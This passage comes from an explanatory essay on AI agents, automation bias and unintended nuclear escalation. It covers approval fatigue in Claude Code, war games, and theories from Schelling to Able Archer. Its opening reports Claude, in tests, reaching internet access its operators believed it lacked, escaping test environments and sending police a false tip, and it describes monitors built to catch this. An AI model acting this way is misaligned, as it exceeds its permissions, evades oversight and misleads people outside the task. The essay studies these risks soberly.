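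Anthropic says that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. Its main response was to limit what its agents could reach, by turning off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a reactor shutdown, this stop is automatic, and it could cut the time to correction from weeks to almost nothing for the actions it detects. It might not detect a false tip sent through an ordinary form.

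### "A bomb cannot decide to explode"

Some people conclude from behaviour like this that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because a bomb cannot decide to explode. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a related point in his book *Nexus* (2024), where he contrasts AI, which can make decisions by itself, with knives and bombs, which do not decide whom to kill. Harari uses the contrast to argue that AI is a new kind of danger. Concluding that nuclear weapons are safer takes three premises:

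1. A nuclear weapon does harm only if people decide to use it.
2. An AI agent can take harmful actions that nobody decided on.
3. A technology that can do harm only through a human decision is safer than one that can do harm without it.

The first premise is almost true. No nuclear weapon has exploded without an order, but at Goldsboro in 1961 a single switch prevented an accidental nuclear explosion. The premise also leaves out how people come to decide. Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation because of a false warning. If Carter had agreed, a person would have started a nuclear war because of a machine's error.

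The Philadelphia tip is enough to establish the second premise. Somebody at Anthropic started the test, but nobody decided to mislead the police.

The third premise is wrong as a general rule. A reactor's emergency shutdown acts without a human decision and makes the reactor safer. The comparison should rest on expected harm, and by that measure nuclear weapons look far worse than the agents of 2026. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the probability of an inadvertent nuclear launch between the United States and Russia was 0.9% a year. If the resulting war killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be 900,000 deaths a year. Even if the estimate is 1,000 times too high, the toll would be 900 deaths a year, which is more than anyone has attributed to the incidents described here.

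The usual reply to the claim is that an agent can do only what its permissions and connections allow. An agent that can only read and write text files cannot launch a missile, however badly it behaves. Operators can also remove a connection in an afternoon, as Anthropic did with internet access, whereas dismantling a nuclear arsenal takes years. On this view, the danger depends on what people connect an agent to, so a simple program that controls a missile would be more dangerous than a highly capable one that does not.

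The reply is correct, but operators do not always know what their agents can reach. In the four cases of unauthorised access, the people running the tests believed that Claude had no internet connection. In other cases, Claude found ways to reach data its operators had not meant to give it. An agent's effective limit is everything it can reach, including through other people's mistakes, which can be much more than its listed permissions allow.

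The designers of an AI agent's restrictions have to plan for the agent trying to get around them, as well as for all the usual threats, and this problem grows as agents become more capable. A nuclear warhead does not try to bypass its own lock, called a permissive action link, or become more able to do so while in storage, so the lock's designers only have to plan for threats such as thieves, rogue crews and accidents.

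An agent can also affect events through the people who read what it writes, and no technician can disconnect that channel. An agent with no link to any weapon could still give an official a persuasive but false report that an attack was under way, and the official would then be the only check on a response.

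## When human approval is no real check

An official who receives a false report from an AI agent can still refuse to act on it. But a person at a gate stops mistakes reliably only under four conditions:

1. They have enough time and attention for this particular decision.
2. Some of their information comes from outside the machine they are checking.
3. They are able to judge that information.
4. They are free to refuse, without disobeying an order or risking punishment for the delay.

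Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts give a similar list in *Meaning-less human control* (2021), after reviewing air-defence systems. In their view, operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's decisions. They argue that automation has left many operators without these things, so human control often exists in name only.

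The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, and most of what they knew about the aircraft came from the software that had misclassified it. Petrov had reasons to doubt his satellites in 1983, but his instructions did not allow him to hold back the warning.

People can fail to check a system even when they have plenty of time. The British Post Office had years to question its accounting software, which wrongly showed money missing from local branches. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of the people running those branches were thieves than that the software was faulty. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that 736 of them were wrongfully prosecuted.

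This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may follow a wrong instruction, or fail to act because no alarm sounded.

### Patriot, Aegis and Iran Air 655

The US Navy's Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system, works much like the Army's Patriot and also has a mode that fires without human approval. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services used them.

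The Army trusted the system enough to make automatic firing the default in its 2002 guidance, and it trained operators through rote drills. An operator trained this way can technically refuse a shot but has little reason to think that refusing is part of the job.

The Navy trusted its sailors more. Several of them take part in identifying each aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. But on 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

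The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before. The crew had correct information but only minutes to use it, and they had strong reasons to expect an enemy.

More information would not necessarily have helped. When ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. A stall warning sounded, but it was one of so many alerts that the crew did not recognise the stall, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic.

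Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither service's policy removes the risk. Their comparison cannot show which policy is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents in two very different conflicts. Scepticism about a machine does not always make people slower to fire. A Navy training manual they quote from 1991, three years after the disaster, warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, but told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct reply and time was short.

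### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants practised five times, then had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

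People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people who knew a little more and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

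The participants were also poor judges of aircraft, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who cannot do a task are a weak check on a machine that does it, however sceptical they are.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. The last three rows of the table cover only the easier rounds, and cases in which AI advice contradicted the person's first answer.

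| | Cadets | Similar civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all disagreements | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all disagreements | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets were about half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Civilians changed between 11% and 12% in both cases.

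Both groups were much more likely to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times. If that was 8.3% of the times the advice was wrong, the AI was wrong in about 240 of their 516 disagreements and right in about 275. The cadets rejected correct advice 229 times, or in about 83% of those 275 cases. The same calculation gives about 89% for civilians.

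Some of those people may simply have been confident in their own answers. They had also answered before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the machine's classification from the start. The experiment may therefore understate automation bias in real air defence. The Vincennes crew may have misread their display rather than distrusted it, although Kahn and colleagues count the incident as another case of people rejecting a correct machine.

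### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running computer programs, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate does not prove carelessness. In a better test of whether users are careless, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in an artificial environment. At one point in each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. A program that automatically checks each proposed action judged the same commands.

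| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands the check caught, but only six of the 116 it missed (5%). If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the check, and this common-cause problem limits the value of a second person at any gate.

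Anthropic sells the product, and its comparison does not report how often the automated check blocked safe commands, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also not risking their own code. The automated check also did better in Anthropic's data from real use, but this evidence is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two, so the groups may have been doing different work.

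Tired users also remove the approval step. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off approvals or told the tool to stop requesting approval for a certain kind of command. In doing so, they replace a narrow authorisation with a broad one, often to save a few seconds. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

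Improving the machine can make the human check worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 1,000 correct proposals has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### When the machine is the better judge

In 2016, Scharre used chess as a model of how people and machines could work together. At the time, a person teamed with a chess program could still hope to beat a program playing alone. Programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is far more likely to make the move worse than to improve it.

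Chess is an unusually favourable case for the machine, because its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. Experimental results on other tasks are more mixed. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

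The result of combining human and AI judgment depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The bird experts were apparently good enough to know when to use the AI's answer, while the people judging reviews often overruled it when it was right.

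These experiments mostly count every mistake equally, but a gate is worth having when taking a wrong action does much more harm than blocking a right one. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong (again, the numbers are invented). A person blocks 30 of the wrong actions and 57 of the right ones. Mistakes rise from 50 to 20 + 57 = 77, so the machine alone is more accurate. But if each wrong action taken does ten units of harm and each right action blocked does one, total harm falls from 500 units to 20 × 10 + 57 = 257.

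Now suppose that whatever misleads the machine usually misleads the person too, so the person blocks only five of the wrong actions. Total harm is 45 × 10 + 57 = 507, slightly more than with no person. The person is less accurate than the machine in both cases, and the gate helps only if the person's mistakes differ from the machine's.

Those who want to keep human approval therefore have to show that the person can catch errors the machine misses. There is some reason to expect this in nuclear warning, since a person may know about a diplomatic letter or a political crisis that the software does not account for. But the person loses that advantage if he or she learns about them from the same software.

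### Influence before the decision

In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks what "in the loop" would mean for a president "being informed only by screens driven by GPT", the family of language models behind ChatGPT. The president would still decide, but would have no independent way to check the facts.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) thinks AI is more likely to influence nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear command system. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into nuclear command, but considers its use in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional weapons, all but certain. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports for a routine purpose, and the summary might later end up in an assessment for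 the president. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading.

AI is already speeding up conventional targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in one American unit, using a system called Maven, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one would be responsible for more than 100 times as many. The smaller group could still follow a rule that a human must approve every target, but that person would have much less time for each.

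In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces began planning a response because of the report, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Officials found the error and stopped the operation shortly before they were due to intercept the ship, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

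Accurate information can also distort a decision. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war against Iran and could choose to end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

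When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%. But support for using either one rose to 40%, because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore change the decision without telling the decision-maker anything false. The experiment did not involve AI, and human planners have always had this power over presidents. AI would add to it if software wrote the options faster than anyone could check what it had left out.

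Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would at least tell leaders which assessments to question. It would not help much in a crisis lasting only a few minutes unless leaders also had another source to consult.

### Remedies and their results

The West Point experiment is some evidence that training helps, but not proof. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, knew more about AI and had chosen a military career, any of which might explain part of the gap. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for AI background and practice scores. The cadets were better at rejecting wrong advice but not noticeably better at accepting correct advice, so the two skills may need different training.

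Warnings to pay attention have often failed. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and to suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Regulators opened an investigation into the new version four months later, as the 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues recounts.

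Checking a machine's output against independent data has the best record in real emergencies, including the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Research on automation bias cited by Kahn and colleagues also supports designs that make people verify an answer themselves. Machine explanations are less dependable, because those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Asking for approval less often may help too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. People may think harder about plans, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, not because it is dangerous.

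Forcing people to slow down can reduce overreliance on AI. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong recommendations less often than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Users who dislike a safeguard may switch it off, as many of Claude Code's users did.

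A forced delay is also useless when a missile will land in 60 seconds. It suits decisions that can wait, which may include nuclear retaliation if enough submarines would survive the attack. Winnefeld's plan, for example, would delay retaliation for a few hours.

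## From accident to war: theories of unintended escalation

None of the accidents and false alarms described so far led to a war. To start one, a mistaken shot or launch has to provoke a response from another government, and usually a further response to that. Whether this happens depends on what each government thinks the other is doing, and on how much time it has to find out.

### Four ways a conflict can grow

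The RAND study *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008) divides escalation into three types according to what the escalating side intended. Cold War strategists also worried about a fourth, which they called catalytic war.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A government knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage or send a signal | In the First World War, Germany begins unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy |
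| Inadvertent | A government acts on purpose but does not know that the act crosses the other side's line | In 1950, UN forces advance into North Korea, and China enters the war |
| Accidental | Forces do something their leaders did not intend | On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake |
| Catalytic | An outsider provokes two states into a conflict with each other | In November 2008, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister threatens Pakistan's president, and Pakistan puts its air force on alert |

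One conflict can involve several types of escalation. German aircraft bombed London by accident, and the British deliberately raided Berlin the following night. That raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities deliberately for months.

In Korea, American officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that the warning had failed. Historians long assumed that the line whose crossing would bring China into the war was the Yalu river, on China's border. Chinese records suggest that it was the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas, far to the south.

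Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they can't stop a state from crossing a line it doesn't know exists. To prevent such inadvertent escalation, Morgan and colleagues recommend finding out where the enemy's lines are and stating one's own. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and clear rules on when to fire. These remedies can conflict, since forces kept ready to deter an attack have more chances to fire by mistake, and reassurances meant to prevent a misunderstanding may encourage an enemy to push further.

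A human gate can prevent some accidental escalation by catching a malfunction or a wrong target. It does little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because people intend and approve the act itself, as they did with every order to advance in Korea.

### How fear of attack can feed itself

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two sides that both want peace could frighten each other into war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

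Suppose that in a crisis each of two governments has a 5% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and that every percentage point of fear about the other adds half a point (the numbers are invented). Each side sees the other's 5% and rises to 7.5%. Seeing 7.5%, each rises to 8.75%, and the process settles at 10%. In general, a starting chance *b* settles at

b / (1 − k)

where *k* is how much each point of fear adds. If *k* is 0.9, the same 5% grows to 50%. If *k* is 1 or more, it keeps rising until an attack is certain.

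Schelling wanted to know whether rational players who understood the trap would still fall into it, and his first model gave a different answer. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war that both start at once is worth 0. A side that strikes alone gets *s*, and a side that waits and is struck loses *l*. Each side also has a known probability *p* of attacking when it should not, perhaps because its leader is irrational or because someone launches the force by mistake. Waiting is then better than attacking as long as

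(1 − p)(1 − s) > p × l

The left side is what a government gains by waiting if the other holds back, and the right side is what it loses by waiting if the other attacks. Schelling set *s* and *l* at 0.5, so waiting is better until *p* reaches 50%. Below that level, both governments wait and their fear adds nothing to the original risk, but above it both attack. The gradual build-up in the first example is more plausible if neither government knows the other's exact threshold for attacking.

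The breaking point depends on how much a surprise attack achieves. If new weapons raise both *s* and *l* to 0.9, the breaking point falls from 50% to 10%. A risk of accidental attack that both sides could previously tolerate would now make each of them strike first, even though accidents had become no more likely. Missile submarines that can survive an attack raise the breaking point, because they reduce both the gain from striking first and the loss from being struck.

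### Alerts that react to each other

Schelling's players can only attack or wait, but real forces have many levels of readiness, and each side watches the other's. Paul Bracken, in a 1983 book on nuclear command, and Bruce Blair, in later work, described how this could join two arsenals into one system:

1. During a crisis, one government sends submarines to sea and disperses its bombers so that they will survive an attack.
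2. The other side's satellites and radio intercepts detect the movements but not the reason for them. Preparing to survive an attack looks much like preparing to launch one.
3. The other side raises its own alert.
4. The first side detects this and takes it as confirmation of its fears.

Each round can also hasten the handover of usable weapons that Arceneaux warns about. Blair particularly stressed the vulnerability of the command posts, which gave both sides a reason to launch on warning and could make the last rounds of the cycle very short.

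Something similar happened with armies in July 1914. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, wanted to keep Britain out of the war. But the army's mobilisation plan sent troops into Belgium to seize the railway junction at Liège, which would trigger Britain's treaty commitment to defend Belgium. According to Morgan and colleagues, only the German army could have explained this to him. He approved the mobilisation without knowing its full scope.

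The evidence from nuclear crises is less alarming. In October 1973 the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to discourage the Soviet Union from intervening in the Arab-Israeli war. Soviet leaders decided not to respond with an alert, and the escalation stopped.

### Conventional attacks that threaten nuclear forces

In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen identified a way that a conventional war in Europe could become nuclear without an accident or a false alarm. In such a war, NATO planned to attack Soviet air-defence radars and the missile submarines in the Arctic. These attacks would have deprived Soviet leaders of part of their early warning and part of their retaliatory force. Fearing that they would soon be helpless against an American nuclear strike, they might have used nuclear weapons while they still could. Morgan and colleagues point out that a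 Soviet leader, unlike an American academic, could not have discussed this danger openly without drawing attention to the weakness.

James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, extended the argument in 2018 to what he called "entanglement", the use of the same command systems for nuclear and conventional forces. The American satellites that detect a nuclear missile launch also detect conventional missiles, and some communications satellites carry orders to both kinds of force. An enemy fighting a conventional war therefore has military reasons to attack them. American leaders might see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, or fear losing the ability to limit the damage from one.

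In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird imagines a war in the Baltic around 2030. As part of a campaign to drive out a Russian invasion force, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. Moscow could see this as the start of an attempt to dismantle the defences that protect its nuclear arsenal. Nothing malfunctions in this scenario, and the danger would be much the same if an officer approved every target.

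### The case that wars do not start by accident

Sceptics reply that these mechanisms rarely produce wars. In a pre-emptive war, a state strikes because it believes an enemy is about to attack, which is the situation Schelling described. The political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such wars in a century, according to the Carnegie Council: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a best estimate that 29% of 79 major wars since Napoleon's time, or about 23, were either pre-emptive or preventive. Preventive wars aim at a more distant threat and give governments time to plan. The difference between the two counts suggests that most of the 23 were preventive.

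Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues in *Wars are not accidents* that leaders usually find a way to avoid escalation. The United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in 1962. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel, but neither event started a full-scale war. Governments also have political reasons not to strike first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders expected Egypt and Syria to attack that day but decided against striking first, largely to keep American support.

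There is also no clear case of a war that began by accident. The closest may be the Gulf of Tonkin incident. On 4 August 1964, two days after a real attack on one of them, two American destroyers reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that never took place. The United States bombed North Vietnam, and Congress authorised the president to use force. The false report made a war easier to start, but *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, notes that the defence secretary appears to have lied about the incident because he already wanted deeper American involvement.

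The record supports the sceptics' view that such wars are rare, but they can be very destructive. Two of Reiter's three cases, the First World War and Korea, together killed many millions of people, and both are among the main examples of inadvertent escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds*. Historians still disagree about whether the First World War was inadvertent, since many believe that Germany wanted a war in 1914 and used the crisis to get one. Most of the examples of restraint involve leaders who had hours or days to think, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if leaders had only minutes.

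### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It held similar exercises every year, but this one used new message formats and came weeks after Petrov's false alarm. Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and Soviet planners had long feared that an exercise might be used to hide one.

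Soviet commanders put some air units in East Germany and Poland on alert. American intelligence records declassified in 2021 describe fighter-bombers in East Germany loaded with nuclear bombs and ready to take off within 30 minutes. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the alert level of real American forces in response. The exercise ended on schedule, and the Soviet units stood down.

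The first three steps of Bracken's cycle occurred, with an exercise in place of a real alert, but the fourth did not. A 1990 review for President George H. W. Bush concluded that the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It called Perroots's decision fortunate but poorly informed, because he did not know how worried the Soviets were.

Historians such as Simon Miles doubt that the world was close to war. The Soviet military knew NATO's annual exercises well, and there is no good evidence that the top leaders in Moscow expected an attack that week or considered launching one. The sceptics are probably right about the leaders' intentions, but the loaded aircraft show that an exercise could change the readiness of real nuclear forces, which would have made a second misunderstanding more dangerous. If Perroots had recommended an alert, Soviet officers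 would have had to interpret a real alert as well as an exercise.

### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies at almost three times the speed of sound, into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody when it crashed near the town of Mian Channu about seven minutes after launch. India at first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed procedures.

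Pakistan's air defences tracked the missile, and the military announced the crash the next day. India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, calling it deeply regrettable. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. According to press reports, Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong.

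The launch supports the theorists' claim that a nuclear-armed state can fire a missile at another by mistake, but it also supports the sceptics, because Pakistan did not respond with force. A single missile without a warhead, heading for no obvious target, made little sense as an attack, and the two countries were not in a crisis. The harm was over within minutes, so Pakistan lost nothing by waiting. A machine programmed to return fire at the launch site of any incoming missile would have struck India before anyone could ask what had happened.

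The same accident would have been much harder to explain in May 2025, when India and Pakistan were exchanging missile strikes and India was reportedly using the BrahMos. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of the missiles carried a nuclear warhead.

### When both sides use autonomous weapons

Morgan and colleagues called it almost axiomatic in 2008 that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". Autonomous weapons challenge this idea. Suppose a patrol drone sinks a foreign boat. If its sensor failed, the escalation is accidental. If the drone correctly applied a rule that its designers thought harmless, the result is closer to inadvertent escalation, since a commander meant to send the drone but nobody meant to sink that boat. The other country sees only the sinking, and the drone's owner may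 need days to work out which explanation is true. Even then, the other country may not believe a true explanation, because it is easy to lie about a malfunction.

Leaders would also have less time to act. Laird argues that a state facing weapons that act at machine speed would fear a sudden, decisive attack and feel pressure to strike first. In Schelling's model, this is a rise in *s* and *l*. Even if a war didn't begin with a pre-emptive strike, the fighting could move faster than leaders can exchange messages. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", a danger similar to the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

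Machines might also misread an adversary's signals. A government may slow its attacks to show that it is willing to talk. Laird warns that machines programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat the pause as a chance to advance, or mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. People misread signals too. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation.

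### What the war games found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports an early war game about such a conflict. China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of AI-enabled and uncrewed systems. Fukuda, writing for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, describes the moves:

1. The United States and Japan held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
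2. On the advice of its AI, China used a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the move and could not tell what it meant.
3. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. The United States and Japan sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of the uncrewed ones.
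5. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China declared victory, while the American players said they would next have considered attacking its aircraft carriers.

The Chinese attacks may have seemed low-risk because they destroyed only machines. The American and Japanese players still found them unacceptable, and their reply killed people. This is the same kind of inadvertent escalation as in Korea, but the lack of crews probably made the first attacks easier to order.

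RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, so the other side could misread a setting meant for defence. According to Fukuda's summary, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side was closer to the first arrangement, but it kept having to react to China. A military that fears losing the initiative may therefore be reluctant to keep its human gates.

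A single game in which people guessed how future machines would behave is weak evidence, and human planners can produce similar results. In a 2014 simulation described in *Regional Net Assessment* (2014), China avoided hitting American forces, not realising that it had already done enough to bring the United States into the war. The United States then struck the Chinese mainland, crossing China's red line. To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with and without autonomous systems, and none of these games did that.

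Newer war games have not settled the question. CNAS tested possible US-Chinese rules for uncrewed systems in a game about a crisis in the South China Sea. According to Breaking Defense, both sides had large fleets of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. CNAS warns that either side might set such rules aside in a serious crisis, partly because uncrewed systems would then provide a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a milder step than risking people's lives.

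### Could machines show more restraint?

There is also a case that machines could make escalation less likely. A pilot who expects an attack may fire in self-defence, but a drone has no crew to protect and can be fired on without firing back. Governments can also accept the loss of a drone more easily. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea. The drone crashed, but no wider conflict followed.

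AI advisers may also be more cautious than people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human team with an AI in a simulated crisis over the Taiwan Strait. The human team threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait. The AI consistently recommended more defensive steps to minimise confrontation. This is the opposite of the behaviour in Payne's nuclear games, so caution seems to depend on the model and the instructions. A defensive adviser might recommend too weak a response to an enemy that stops only when it meets resistance.

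Faster warning could also give leaders more time, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects a country's use of AI to depend on how confident it is that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. A vulnerable state may see speed as its only protection and accept dangerous automation that a confident state has little reason to risk. AI could add to that vulnerability by helping an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles. But Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make them easy to destroy, because an attacker would have to track all of them at once and hit them before they moved.

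A drone programmed never to fire first would apply that rule more consistently than a frightened crew, as long as its software worked, but its owner would have difficulty proving this to the other side. CNAS notes that outsiders can check a drone's position, markings and movements, but cannot readily tell whether it is under remote control or what rules govern its use of force. The owner could also change the rule overnight with a software update. An enemy that did become certain the drone would not fire first could safely move into position for a surprise attack.

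## Automatic retaliation: removing the human on purpose

A machine that follows its rules rigidly can frighten an enemy as well as reassure one. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat that a sane leader might not carry out. Once an enemy's warheads have landed, retaliation cannot undo the damage and would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack. If the leaders are dead, there may be nobody to order it. A threat to start a nuclear war over something smaller, such as an ally's territory, is even harder to believe, because the war would probably destroy the country that started it. A government worried about these doubts has a reason to want less human control, since a machine would carry out the threat regardless.

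### The doomsday machine and the game of chicken

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. Its owner would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off. Kahn wrote that a planner might want a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine was hard to beat on the first few qualities but failed on control. Kahn rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and kill them too automatically.

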